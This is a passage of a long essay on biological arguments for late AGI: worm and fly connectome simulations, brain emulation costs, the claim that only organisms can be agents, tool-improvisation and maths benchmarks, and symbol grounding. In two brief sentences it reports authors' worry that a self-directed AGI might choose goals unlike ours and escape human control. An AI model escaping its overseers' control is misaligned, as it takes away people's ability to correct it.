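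The researchers then simulated the same experiment using the connectome. They took the strength of each connection from the wiring data and estimated from gene activity whether it was excitatory or inhibitory. Neuron pairs with a large predicted response tended to respond more strongly than other pairs in the real experiment. But some pairs responded strongly when the simulation predicted almost no response, and many directly connected pairs showed no detectable effect.

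R², a common measure of fit, equals 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always guesses the average response. The connectome simulation scored below 0. Choosing the best possible strengths and signs for the existing connections improved the score, but the fit remained poor, so the connectome was missing more than the strengths and signs of its connections. The researchers also tested mutant worms with a defect in the release of neuropeptides and some other signalling molecules. The wiring predicted the mutants' activity better, though still poorly, which suggests that signals outside the synapses explain part of the mismatch.

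The test may understate the value of a connectome. The worms could not move and were less active than normal worms, and some connections may work only in an animal that is crawling or hungry. The simulation also made simplified assumptions about timing. Even so, the map of measured signals predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than the anatomy did, so measuring how neurons affect one another appears more useful than inferring it from anatomy. In 2023 another group proposed making such measurements for every neuron in the worm and expected to need thousands of hours of experiments.

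More limited models can already reproduce some of the measured behaviour. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) models only a core group of neurons involved in crawling forwards and backwards. Without input, the simulated neurons settle into a state that favours forward movement, a bias an earlier study also found.

### The fruit fly connectome

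Modellers have had more success with the fruit fly, using a much cruder method. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the connectome of an adult female's whole brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Software traced the neurons, and correcting its mistakes took 33 person-years. FlyWire also identifies the main neurotransmitter of most neurons, which helps modellers judge whether a neuron excites or inhibits others.

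Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the map into a simulation the same year. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains how it works. Its neurons simply add up inputs until they fire, losing charge gradually, and all have the same threshold and timing. The effect of neuron A on neuron B is:

strength = sign of A × number of synapses from A to B × constant

The sign is positive if A excites other neurons and negative if it inhibits them. The researchers used one constant for the entire brain and set it by trial and error.

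The model leaves out the actual strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of individual neurons. Yet when the researchers activated its sugar-sensing or water-sensing neurons, it accurately predicted which neurons respond to tastes and are required for a fly to start feeding, according to their paper, as quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*.

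One reason for this success may be that fly brains are very similar to one another. Mineault says that wiring drives their function, whereas learning accounts for much of the function of a mammal's cortex. Worms depend heavily on signals outside the synapses, and most of their neurons probably don't fire in the all-or-nothing way that the fly model assumes. The tests also differed. Shiu's team examined particular circuits, such as the one for feeding, while Randi and colleagues examined most of the pairs of neurons in the worm's head. Still, the fly has about 460 times as many neurons as the worm, and a simple model of its wiring made useful predictions. This is evidence against Big Think's comparison, which assumes that the difficulty of simulating a brain grows in proportion to its number of neurons.

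### The embodied fly of 2026

On 8 March 2026 Michael Andregg, the chief executive of the start-up Eon Systems, announced on X: "We've uploaded a fruit fly." A video showed a virtual fly walking, grooming itself and feeding. DigitalToo's *La mosca virtual con cerebro real* (2026) describes a cycle that repeats every 15 milliseconds:

1. Events in the virtual world, such as contact with food or dust on the antennae, produce currents in the corresponding sensory neurons.
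2. Activity spreads through a simulation of the brain based on the FlyWire connectome.
3. A few output neurons control the body. Two of them, DNa01 and DNa02, control turning, oDN1 sets the forward speed, and MN9 extends the mouthparts.
4. A simulated body with 87 joints moves, which changes what the fly senses next.

The FlyWire map does not include the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which controls the legs and wings. The simulated brain could set a direction and a speed, but without a nerve cord it needed other software to work out how to move each leg. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* gives this as one reason to reject the claim.

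Andregg also claimed 91% behavioural accuracy. Phonandroid's *Le cerveau d'une mouche a-t-il vraiment été transféré dans un ordinateur ?* (2026) reports that Shahab Bakhtiari, a neuroscientist at the University of Montreal, thought Eon's blog post was not enough to validate its claims. Alexander Bates, a neurobiologist at Harvard, had expected a detailed account of the whole method. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon had published code for the brain model but not for its link to the body.

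People who favour brain emulation were critical too. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* reports that Kenneth Hayworth, an adviser to Eon, said he had told the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Carboncopies' *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* calls for agreed definitions and standards of validation. Eon Systems' own technical post, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more cautious, describing the fly as "very much a work-in-progress".

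Two weeks after the announcement, another team made a simulated fly walk using a network based on the connectome of the worm *C. elegans*. *The digital sphinx* describes how the team connected this network to the fly's body through a second network, which they trained by trial and error until the legs moved like a walking fly's. A reviewer of the paper wrote that its main purpose was to dispel Eon's claims, and The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* presents it as a warning about using deep learning to model biology. If a network based on a worm's connectome can make a fly walk, lifelike walking is weak evidence that a brain model is correct. The experiment doesn't directly refute Eon, however, because Eon used specific fly neurons to steer the body.

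Newer connectomes remove one of the obstacles. In June 2026 researchers published a map of a fly's brain and nerve cord together, with about 160,000 neurons. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly* reports that circuits near the relevant body parts, rather than a single command centre in the brain, often control behaviour. A map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with more than 166,000 neurons, followed in September.

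Hobbyists soon connected simulations of the male fly to video games. In the version that plays *Doom*, the developers chose which cells would trigger which commands, as ilSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM* (2026) explains. Mineault looked for the source code of such demonstrations and concluded that most of the demonstrations he found do not connect sensing to movement through the fly's own wiring. For example, the simulated fly that plays the rhythm game *Beat Saber* makes little use of what it sees and fails on any song except the one used in training. He considers a full loop from the senses to movement through an intact connectome an unsolved research problem.

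### A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex

The largest dense map of a mouse's brain, published by the MICrONS project in 2025, covers one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, or about 0.2% of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that it contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. A fly's brain has slightly more neurons but only about a tenth as many synapses. Software detected the synapses automatically, and people have so far corrected only a small fraction of the neurons. Many of the nerve fibres in the block come from cells outside it, so a simulation of the block alone would lack much of its normal input.

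Researchers are now working on volumes of ten cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3% of a mouse's brain. In March 2026 The Decoder reported that Eon planned to emulate a whole mouse brain of 70 million neurons within two years. That schedule looks very optimistic given how little of the brain anyone has mapped in enough detail.

Simulating a human brain is much further off. In a sample of about one cubic millimetre of human cortex, researchers have identified roughly 16,000 cells but fully checked only 104 neurons.

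### The cost of an emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which matches a brain's outputs, from an emulation, which matches them by reproducing the brain's internal causes at a chosen level of detail. In their example, a language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would recall the memory or report that it had none.

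By one estimate, the cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from $16,500 for the original worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. The cost today may be higher, because mammalian neurons are large and take a lot of work to check. Before compression, the images would take up about an exabyte (a billion gigabytes) for a mouse and more than 2,000 times as much for a human.

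Computing speed is a smaller problem, at least with simplified neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain would take about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which one advanced chip can supply. The simulation would also need one to two terabytes of memory, several times what such a chip holds.

The most serious shortage is of data from living brains. Researchers can slice and photograph dead tissue for as long as they like, but they can record activity only while the animal is alive. Nobody has simultaneously recorded every spike from more than 90% of any animal's neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues expect this to remain extremely difficult in mammals, so modellers will have to infer what neurons do from their structure and chemistry. That inference worked poorly in the worm, so the survey recommends getting it to work in small animals first.

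Progress is slow partly because the field is small. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

### From brain emulation to AGI

All this is strong evidence that AGI will arrive late if it takes the form of a human brain emulation, unless other AI systems greatly speed up the work. AI has already made tracing neurons much cheaper, so such a speedup is possible, but it would probably mean that some other kind of advanced AI came first.

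As an argument about AGI in general, the worm argument meets the necessity condition only if AGI has to copy a brain. Of the three routes to human-level software that Allen and Greaves considered, only duplicating a brain requires a faithful simulation. A worm simulation is wrong if it turns left where the real worm would turn right, even if both reach the food, whereas an AGI only has to do the work well. For example, Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes a simulated fly controlled by a neural network that learned from recordings of real flies. It reveals little about how a fly's brain is wired, but it walks, flies and steers by sight without using a connectome. Eon's fly did not fly in its video.

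AI has also advanced without a complete simulation of a worm. OpenWorm began in 2011, the year Allen and Greaves complained that no program could make an inference about a tightrope walker. Since then, worm models have progressed to crawling and following a chemical, while GPT-5 has scored 57% on the AGI scale by Hendrycks and colleagues. The failure to simulate a worm is not evidence that the remaining 43% requires copying a brain, though a sceptic can still maintain that it does.

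In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, Byrnes doubts that scientists will fully understand even the simplest worm's nervous system in the foreseeable future, but he thinks brain-inspired AGI doesn't need details such as spiking neurons.

A weaker version of the argument is that the worm shows how little anyone knows about what produces intelligence. This is partly right. Zanichelli and colleagues say it is still unclear which biological details a faithful emulation needs, including whether it needs glial cells. People who cannot settle such questions for a worm should not be confident about how much computing a human brain does. The weaker argument is therefore a reason to doubt precise forecasts based on the brain, whether they predict that artificial general intelligence will arrive early or late.

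However, ignorance about brains makes the date of AGI more uncertain without making it later. Worm simulations would also be incomplete whether AGI was near or far, because few people work on them, the recordings are lacking, and the developers of language models don't need the results. So the shortcomings of these simulations should hardly change a forecast of when AGI will arrive.

The weaker argument is most persuasive about learning. A worm can learn to associate a smell with food, but neither OpenWorm nor BAAIWorm can, and GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories. Perhaps they all fail because nobody understands how a nervous system keeps learning throughout life. But although scientists don't know how the worm's own cells learn the association, a programmer can easily write code that strengthens a link between a smell and food whenever the two occur together. An AI system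 that works like a skilled employee would also have to build up knowledge over years without losing what it already knew, and studying an animal that lives for about two weeks may not reveal much about how to do that.

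## The claim that only organisms can be agents

A worm keeps itself alive, which no AI system does. It feeds, repairs its cells and backs away from harm, and nobody assigned it these goals. In *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), the computer scientist Roli, the biologist and philosopher Jaeger, and the theoretical biologist Kauffman argue that this difference rules out AGI on any ordinary computer. They think faster chips and better brain science would not help, because the limit comes from the nature of algorithms.

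The argument has four steps:

1. A generally intelligent agent must find and exploit new affordances, which are the opportunities and obstacles that things present to an agent with particular goals and abilities.
2. Nobody can list an object's possible uses in advance, and one use does not follow logically from another.
3. An algorithm can only make deductions within a fixed set of categories, its ontology, which its designers supply.
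4. A robot's controller is also an algorithm, so a body does not remove the limit.

They conclude that no algorithm can be a true AGI, although they allow that AI systems may still acquire "quite impressive and general abilities".

### The engine block and the coconut

For the first step, Roli and colleagues borrow a list of the abilities that make up general intelligence. They think programs already do well at some, such as reasoning and learning. Nobody has fully formalised the others, which include common sense, coping with ambiguity, choosing goals and finding new ways to represent knowledge. People use these abilities when they improvise. For instance, someone might stop a ceiling leak by wrapping a cork in a waxed rag, pushing it into the hole and taping it in place.

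The second step uses the example of an engine block. Engineers design it to propel a car, but it can also serve as a paperweight, a tractor chassis, a wine rack (with bottles in the cylinder bores) or something to crack coconuts on. Roli and colleagues call the number of uses indefinite, by which they mean that nobody can state them all beforehand, not that there are infinitely many. Knowing that the block makes a good paperweight doesn't help anyone deduce that it can crack coconuts, because the first use depends on its weight and the second on its hard corners.

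A planning program could work out that an engine block can crack coconuts if its programmers had encoded that the block has rigid, sharp corners, that breakable things break when they hit such corners, and that coconuts are breakable. Roli and colleagues argue that the program would then have discovered nothing new. They compare its possibilities to Lego bricks, which fit together in an enormous number of ways, but only in ways their maker intended. Someone with sticky tape and a cutter could also combine the bricks in other ways. Roli and colleagues think learning from statistics doesn't help either, because evidence can make a program more confident that engine blocks are good paperweights but won't lead it to the idea of cracking coconuts with them.

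The fourth step puts the program into a robot that has to open a coconut using only the engine block. Moving at random, the robot bumps into the block and registers something hard and sharp. It cannot tell that hardness and sharpness matter to the task, or that pushing the block to the left does not. Opening the coconut may take several coordinated actions, and the early ones give no sign of progress, so the robot can find the right sequence only by luck. Dreyfus illustrated the same difficulty with the horse race, though his example involved facts rather than physical objects.

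### Why a cell has goals

On this account, organisms escape the limit because they have goals of their own. Roli and colleagues explain these goals by how living things are organised. They define a constraint as something that shapes a process without being changed by it. For example, an enzyme speeds up a reaction and comes out unaltered, and blood vessels direct the flow of blood. In an organism, the constraints produce one another. A cell's enzymes help to make its proteins and fats, some of these form the membrane, and the membrane controls the chemical conditions in which new enzymes fold into working shapes. This circular dependence, called organizational closure, allows autopoiesis, the continual self-production and self-repair of a living system.

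A cell has to take in energy and do work to maintain itself, and if it stops, it dies. Some things are therefore good or bad for it, whether or not it can think. Roli and colleagues count a cell as an agent if it also regulates its own boundary and can select among several responses to its surroundings. By these criteria, a bacterium that swims towards sugar is an agent.

AI textbooks use the word "agent" for anything that senses and acts, much as Ma and Narayanan do. Roli and colleagues object that such a system's inputs fully determine its outputs, even if chance plays a part, so nothing it does originates in its own organisation. They argue that because the system doesn't want anything, nothing is relevant to it, and it has no reason to notice a sharp corner.

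Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, turns this into three contrasts between organisms and algorithms:

- **Autopoiesis.** An organism makes itself and therefore has a built-in goal, to go on existing. People supply both an algorithm's goals and the computer it runs on.
- **Embodiment.** Engineers keep software and hardware as separate as possible, so that one machine can run any program. In a cell, the two produce each other, since genes carry the sequences of the enzymes that read and copy genes.
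- **Large and small worlds.** Every problem in an algorithm's small world is well defined. An organism lives in a large world, where information is scarce, ambiguous and sometimes misleading, so it must work out what its problem is before it can solve it.

Jaeger explains in an interview, *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (Brain Inspired, 2026), that chess is a small world. The number of possible moves is enormous, but the rules determine which are legal in any position.

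Jaeger expects that if AGI ever arrives, it will come from a biological laboratory. *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?* similarly proposes that giving AGI the autonomy people want implies recreating an organism's dependence on its environment. Its abstract adds that this may not be feasible and that the result may not be controllable.

If AGI needs autopoiesis, the delay condition is easy to meet. Jaeger points out that even the most adaptable chips can rearrange their circuits only within limits that engineers set, and no computer builds its own parts as a cell does. The argument therefore depends on the necessity condition, that AGI does need autopoiesis.

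### The replies to four objections

Roli and colleagues anticipate the objection that deep learning finds patterns nobody specified. They answer that people still choose the variables, the training data and the measure of success, so the system's ontology is implicitly predefined. But a language model's training data covers much of what people have ever written about. If everything a model can learn from that text belongs to its ontology, that ontology may include everything a job requires. Calling the ontology implicit also makes the claim very hard to test, because someone can always say afterwards that the data already contained whatever the model did.

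They also consider programs that surprise their makers. A chess program may find a move that no human expected, but the move still follows from the rules and a great deal of calculation. They are right that unpredictable behaviour need not be creative, but if AGI is defined by performance, the move only has to be good.

They largely agree with the objection that future machines may work differently. Their conclusion covers only the kind of algorithms that ordinary computers run, and they mention devices built from living cells as one way around it. They are uneasy about such devices because an AGI that chose its own goals might not share ours and might escape human control.

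The objection they call "quite serious" is that nobody may be able to tell a sophisticated imitation from real agency, in which case their argument might not matter in practice. They admit that people are easily fooled. At the Exploratorium, a science museum in San Francisco, a dot of red light controlled by a simple feedback mechanism seemed to dodge on purpose whenever a visitor reached for it. They reply that their account of agency explains how organisms maintain and repair themselves as well as why their behaviour looks purposeful, and that it lets scientists ask questions that would not arise if they treated organisms as machines.

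This is a reason for biologists to use the concept, but it doesn't answer the objection as it applies to AGI. Suppose a program designs bridges as well as a skilled engineer does. A client who learned that the program doesn't repair itself would know something about how it differs from the engineer, but nothing about whether the bridge will stand.

### Uses that nobody has listed

The fact that nobody can list all the uses of an object does not prove that no algorithm can find them. Nobody has listed every sentence of English, but a short program could print every possible string of letters and spaces in order of length, and each sentence would eventually appear. The program would also print a description of every use of an engine block that anyone could put into words, even if the programmer had thought of none of them.

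Such a program would be useless in practice. With 26 letters and a space, there are 27¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴³, strings of 100 characters, and nearly all are gibberish. Guessing well and recognising a good guess are hard, but a hard problem is not necessarily uncomputable. Turing proved in 1936 that some problems are beyond any algorithm. He assumed that a suitable program existed and derived a contradiction. Roli and colleagues offer no such proof for affordances, and their term "indefinite" has no mathematical definition that could support one.

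In *What is consciousness?*, Kauffman and Roli (2021) try to make the argument more mathematical. They argue that because nobody can list the uses of a screwdriver or an engine block, nobody can prove that the two sets of uses are the same or different. They conclude that set theory, numbers and equations do not apply to these uses. But mathematicians routinely reason about sets they cannot list. Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that no list can contain all the real numbers, yet set theory applies to them.

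A similar gap affects the robot. Its arm takes numerical commands, and one of the sequences it can already carry out would pick up the coconut and strike it against the corner of the block, even if its designers never thought about coconuts. The robot may lack a label for this action and a reason to try it, but it could learn both.

Roli and colleagues would answer that all algorithms operate deductively. This is true in the sense that each step of a program follows from its instructions, stored data and inputs. But a program can follow its instructions exactly without being limited to what its designers knew. Suppose a robot is programmed to try actions at random, observe the results and repeat whatever works. What it ends up doing then depends on how coconuts break, and that information comes from its sensors rather than its instructions.

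The point about blind luck is better. If a task takes six steps, with ten options at each, and nothing indicates progress until the end, there are 10⁶ possible sequences to search. If each step showed whether the choice was right, 60 attempts would be enough. Many practical problems are closer to the first case. People face the same problem and cope partly because they already know what is worth trying. Someone who knows that shells break on hard corners might consider two options at each step, which leaves 2⁶, or 64, sequences. A robot with the same knowledge could narrow its search in the same way.

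Kauffman and Roli come close to conceding this. They write that a robot could find such a sequence of new uses only rarely, and over a much longer time than it has for the task. That claim is about speed, so it would be weaker for a robot that made better guesses.

### Whether the brain does something uncomputable

The 2022 paper concludes that even a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, cannot reproduce everything an organism does. Practical obstacles, such as the lack of a good worm simulation, are therefore irrelevant to this conclusion.

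A brain is a physical object. If a computer could calculate the physics of a brain and its surroundings accurately enough, using random numbers for any chance events, the simulated brain would improvise about as well as a real one. If the claim that only organisms can be agents is about behaviour, it therefore requires brains to depend on some unusual physical process that no computer could calculate, even with unlimited time. Roli and colleagues describe their account of agency as completely scientific and do not name such a process.

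Kauffman and Roli start from the same engine block and infer that the mind must be partly quantum and that living cells may be "trans-Turing systems", able to do what no Turing machine can. Quantum behaviour alone would not give cells this ability, because an ordinary computer can simulate standard quantum mechanics, although the time it needs grows very quickly with the size of the system. The evidence they cite includes reports that random number generators around the world behaved less randomly during events such as the death of Nelson Mandela, and that people can influence an experiment on light by trying to. Few physicists accept such findings, and Kauffman and Roli call for further work to disconfirm or extend part of this evidence, so it is weak support for a forecast.

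Jaeger avoids the problem by conceding, in his 2023 paper, that computers can approximate physical processes and that programs can emulate autopoiesis to some degree. He denies that the emulation would be alive or have real goals. This position requires no new physics, but it changes the conclusion, because a simulated organism that only mimicked agency could still pass any test of its behavior.

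He also relies on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who argued mathematically that every formal model of an organism is incomplete. Roli and colleagues compare this to Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent set of axioms for arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. But they add that mathematicians rarely run into such truths in practice, and that scientists can always extend a model to cover a behaviour it left out. If so, the argument rules out a model of everything an organism can do, but any particular behaviour could still be modelled.

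### Goals from evolution and goals from training

Jaeger might reply that the physics matters less than programs' lack of a reason to act. Yet he explains the bacterium's preference for sugar by evolution. Bacteria that swam towards food left more descendants than others. Training a neural network is similar in that it keeps changes that raise a score, and the finished network acts accordingly. In both cases a process outside the individual shaped what it pursues. People choose the score, whereas nobody designed natural selection. This difference matters for deciding who is responsible for the outcome, but it is less clear why it should affect what the individual can do.

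Jaeger's better reply is that an organism has something at stake because it must work to stay in existence, whereas someone can store a program, delete it and load it again without affecting how well it runs. The contrast is real but not quite as sharp as he suggests, since bacterial spores can lie dormant for years and then revive. It plausibly explains why things matter to a living creature, but it doesn't show that only a creature to which things matter can solve open-ended problems.

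Organisms also have goals that do not serve their own maintenance. A honeybee usually dies after stinging a mammal. Jaeger notes that the benefit to relatives usually explains why organisms sacrifice themselves, which means that evolution gave them a goal that overrides staying alive. A mathematician may spend years on a theorem that does nothing for her health. If evolution and upbringing can produce goals so remote from self-repair, it is not obvious that a system must repair itself for training to give it such goals.

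A language model's answer depends on the question and on the billions of connection strengths set by its training, so two models with different training can answer the same question differently. This contradicts the claim that a program's inputs fully determine its outputs. The connection strengths are a kind of internal history, and although people arranged that history, parents and schools also arrange much of a child's.

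How much this affects a forecast depends on the definition of AGI. The list that Roli and colleagues adopt includes setting one's own goals, so a system that only pursued other people's goals would not qualify. The Forecasting Research Institute asks whether a system can outperform professionals at their work, and most professionals pursue goals that an employer or client has given them. They do have to break vague assignments into smaller goals, but programs already do this to some extent. An AI system with the "impressive and general abilities" that Roli and colleagues think possible might therefore meet the institute's definition of AGI but not theirs.

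### Tests of improvised tool use

The claim that algorithms cannot improvise is easier to check than the claim that they have no goals. *MacGyver* (2023) collected 1,683 problems and had people verify that each requires using objects in unconventional ways. GPT-4 and human volunteers attempted such problems in writing. GPT-4 had broad knowledge but often proposed physically impossible actions.

Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026) built a larger test, *CreativityBench*. They had the language model GPT-5.2 divide about 3,800 household objects into parts, describe the physical properties of each part, and list about 157,000 possible uses, both normal and improvised. The model then took a chosen use, such as opening a taped box with the tip of a key, and devised a situation in which that use would be the best option. The test has about 14,000 tasks. In each, a language model reads a description of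 the situation and of every available object, then chooses an object and the part to use.

On average, ten models chose the right object 51% of the time, but both the right object and the right part only 19% of the time. So when they had the right object, they picked the right part about 37% of the time, whereas a guess would be right about one time in seven because the objects have about seven parts each. The best model, Qwen3-32B, got 26% of the tasks fully right. Prompting the models to reason step by step helped little, and they did worse when the required use was rare.

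These low scores give Roli and colleagues some support, since finding a use is harder for the models than discussing one. But the way Qian and colleagues made the test counts against the stronger claim that an algorithm cannot come up with new uses. GPT-5.2, which is an algorithm, wrote the uses without being given a list of what each part could do. Its training text no doubt described many of these uses, though, and some of the rest may not work.

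GPT-5.2 also scored only 18% on the tasks it had generated. Inventing a problem around a known answer may be easier than finding the answer, or many tasks may have other good answers that the scoring rejects, even though the researchers tried to filter those out. The main results include no human scores, so we can't tell from them how far the models fall short of people. Stronger models have since appeared.

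*Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) describes a second test, in which models received a generated image of a room and could request closer views of objects and their parts before answering. On 333 tasks, no model scored above 24% without special training, and GPT-5.4 scored 19%. The models often inspected the right object but chose the wrong part of it.

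The researchers then trained a small model, which had scored 15.6%, on material from 868 other tasks. It first imitated examples of well-organised searches, then learned to prefer sound reasoning over plausible mistakes, such as describing an edge on a part that the picture does not show. Its score rose to 41.7%, and the average number of turns it took to finish fell from 19 to six. The training and test tasks had no scenes, objects or parts in common, so luck does not explain its shorter, more accurate searches.

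The gain is limited evidence because all the tasks came from the same source, so the model may have partly learned how to score well on this kind of test. More than half its answers were still wrong, and it never touched an object. But if the barrier were inherent to algorithms, a modest amount of training should not have raised the score so much.

### Mathematical insight and the results of 2026

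Roli and colleagues use mathematics as a hard case for their view because it seems to be the human activity most bound by rules. They quote the mathematician William Byers: "The creativity of mathematics does not come out of algorithmic thought." They also cite Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s and compared his work to stumbling around a dark room until he found the light switch, then entering the next dark room. They take each switch to be an insight, which they say is not deductive, inductive or algorithmic.

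Since then, programs have become very good at difficult mathematics. Tier 4 is the hardest level of Epoch AI's FrontierMath problem set and is meant to resemble research. When it appeared in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of it. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems. It then solved the only remaining problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

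The two scores are not strictly comparable. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a revision that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Those errors could have lowered the early scores, but they cannot explain most of the rise.

Either these problems do not require the kind of insight that Wiles described, or an algorithm can do the work that insight does. The first is a serious possibility, because the problems have definite answers and experts chose them knowing that a solution exists, an assurance Wiles did not have. The manuscripts described in The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) make this reply harder to rely on, because they present new results, many with proofs that software can check. OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors, and mathematicians have had little time to judge which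 of the results matter.

Jaeger could answer that a proof belongs to a small world, where every symbol and rule has a fixed definition. His 2023 paper already lists intricate proofs with many steps among the tasks at which algorithms beat people. But that answer would give up part of the joint paper's claim, because the paper's example of insight was the search for a proof. If programs can find proofs, people are left with choosing which problems to work on.

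That is close to the position he took in July 2026, before the September results. He told Brain Inspired that present AI shows plenty of intelligent behaviour if intelligence means solving problems, but that intelligence also includes judging which problems are worth solving. He argued that a machine cannot do this because nothing is good or bad for it. He said his argument rested on the design of computers, not on empirical evidence, which would mean that no test score could refute it. He did not rule out a machine with real judgement, but expected it to need a radically different design that nobody is pursuing.

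No score can refute the argument that only organisms can be agents, so the argument gives no basis for predicting scores either. Jaeger also made predictions that evidence can test. He thought that language models were reaching a plateau, which the FrontierMath results contradict, at least for mathematics. He also expected companies that replace staff with AI to find that it lacks judgement and cannot take responsibility. He may well be right about responsibility, since a firm needs a person to answer for a decision even when a program made it well. That could slow the use of AI, but it would not show that AI is incapable.

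Judgement is harder to measure, but mathematicians could rate research questions without knowing whether a person or a program had proposed them, and check some years later which had led to useful results. If the program's questions did as well as the people's, Jaeger could still say that the program had only simulated judgement. But that claim would be about the program's inner nature, and would no longer be a reason to expect AGI to arrive late.

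## What language models know about a world they have not sensed

Jaeger doubts that a machine can have goals of its own. Some philosophers and scientists also think that a language model doesn't know what the word "coffee" refers to, because it has never drunk any, even though it can write well about the taste. If such knowledge comes only through a body, and general intelligence depends on it, then training on more text will never produce AGI.

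### The symbol grounding problem

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the symbol grounding problem in 1990. He imagined someone who knows no Chinese trying to learn it from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. She looks up one string of characters, finds other strings, looks those up, and never learns what any of them mean. Harnad argued that a program that manipulates symbols is in the same position, and that its output has meaning only because people read meaning into it.

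Harnad's solution gives the senses an essential but limited role. A system must first learn to recognise some things through its senses, such as horses and stripes. It can then learn from words alone that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and recognise the first zebra it meets. Harnad and several colleagues later estimated how many words must be learned through the senses by treating dictionaries as networks of definitions. They found that about 1% of the words were enough to define all the rest.

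In *Language writ large*, a dialogue with ChatGPT, Harnad maintains that language models lack even this first 1%. He suggests that they perform well anyway partly because large enough amounts of human language contain constraints that keep their output coherent. *What General Intelligence Requires* reports his view that training on images wouldn't help, because the images reach the model as statistical codes and so only replace the Chinese-Chinese dictionary with a Chinese-image one. But the human brain also receives light as patterns of electrical signals, so encoding alone can't rule out grounding.

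Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, explain how a model might do without grounding of its own. They compare two ways of getting from a question to a claim about the world. A person can consult reliable texts and interpret them. Alternatively, she can put the question to a language model and interpret its output. For a situation h, meaning what someone knows and wants to find out, P_human(h) is the set of claims that an ideal reader could draw from the texts, and P_AI(h) is the set that the model's output supports. The model is sound in that situation if:

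P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

Any claim in a language model's output that the ideal reader could not have reached is a hallucination, even if it is true. Floridi and colleagues conclude that language models get around the symbol grounding problem, rather than solving it, by using text from people who had already connected the words to things.

Both routes in this comparison go through text. The framework also represents a person's direct experience, but the test of soundness doesn't use it. A model without experience could therefore pass the test wherever a person would have worked from documents, as lawyers and analysts often do. Floridi and colleagues consider hallucinations intrinsic to language models, which would be a practical problem for an employer. Its seriousness depends on how often hallucinations occur, which the framework doesn't predict.

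*Symbols and grounding in large language models* proposes testing whether grounding matters by looking for measurable differences between what grounded and ungrounded systems do with the same concepts. If there are none, there is little basis for saying that grounding matters to the question at hand. The paper is about whether language models are good models of the human mind, but the same approach suits a forecast of AGI, which also depends on what systems can do.

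### People who lack a sense or a limb

In 2021 Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues found that blind adults were less likely than sighted adults to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red, but reasoned about colour in the same way. Both groups expected two bananas or two stop signs to share a colour, but not two cars. They gave similar explanations, and they made similar inferences about invented objects that nobody could have described to them before. These results are nearly the reverse of what the philosopher John Locke thought, which was that someone born blind could memorise facts about colour but never understand it.

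In an earlier study, researchers at the same laboratory asked blind and sighted people about the appearance of animals. The two groups agreed less about colour than about shape, size or texture, even though colour is easy to put into words. The researchers inferred that blind people seem to work out much of an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is, rather than simply memorising what others tell them.

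According to one theory, people understand an action by covertly imitating it with their own motor system. In 2016 Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza tested this theory by studying five people born with no arms or with severely shortened ones. Across eight experiments, these people recognised, predicted and remembered arm and hand actions about as well as people with typical limbs. In a later experiment, where the films showed only a few moving points of light, people born without arms were less accurate with arm actions than with leg actions. Being able to make a movement therefore seems to help when the view is poor, but people can manage without it in ordinary conditions.

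These results show that a person can lack a sense or a limb and still understand much of what they would have learned through it, but not that someone could do so with no senses or limbs at all. A blind person can peel a banana, and a person without hands sees other people use theirs every day. By Harnad's estimate, both have far more than the 1% of words that need to be grounded directly, while a model trained only on text has none.

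### Ratings of 4,442 words

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested how much of this knowledge models can get from text. They used two surveys in which people had rated English words. In one, 829 people rated seven features not tied to a particular sense, such as how pleasant a thing is, how large it is and how easy it is to imagine. In the other, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experience each thing through six senses, including sensations inside the body, and through movements of five parts of the body.

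The researchers gave nearly the same instructions to four models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI and PaLM and Gemini from Google, and ran each model four times. The models' first answers were that they had no body. The researchers then asked how much human beings experience each thing, so the answers were estimates of human experience rather than reports of the models' own.

A correlation of 1 means a model and people rank the words in the same order, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. GPT-4's correlation was 0.93 for pleasantness, 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for movements of the hand and arm. The touch and hand and arm scores were among the models' better results for senses and movement.

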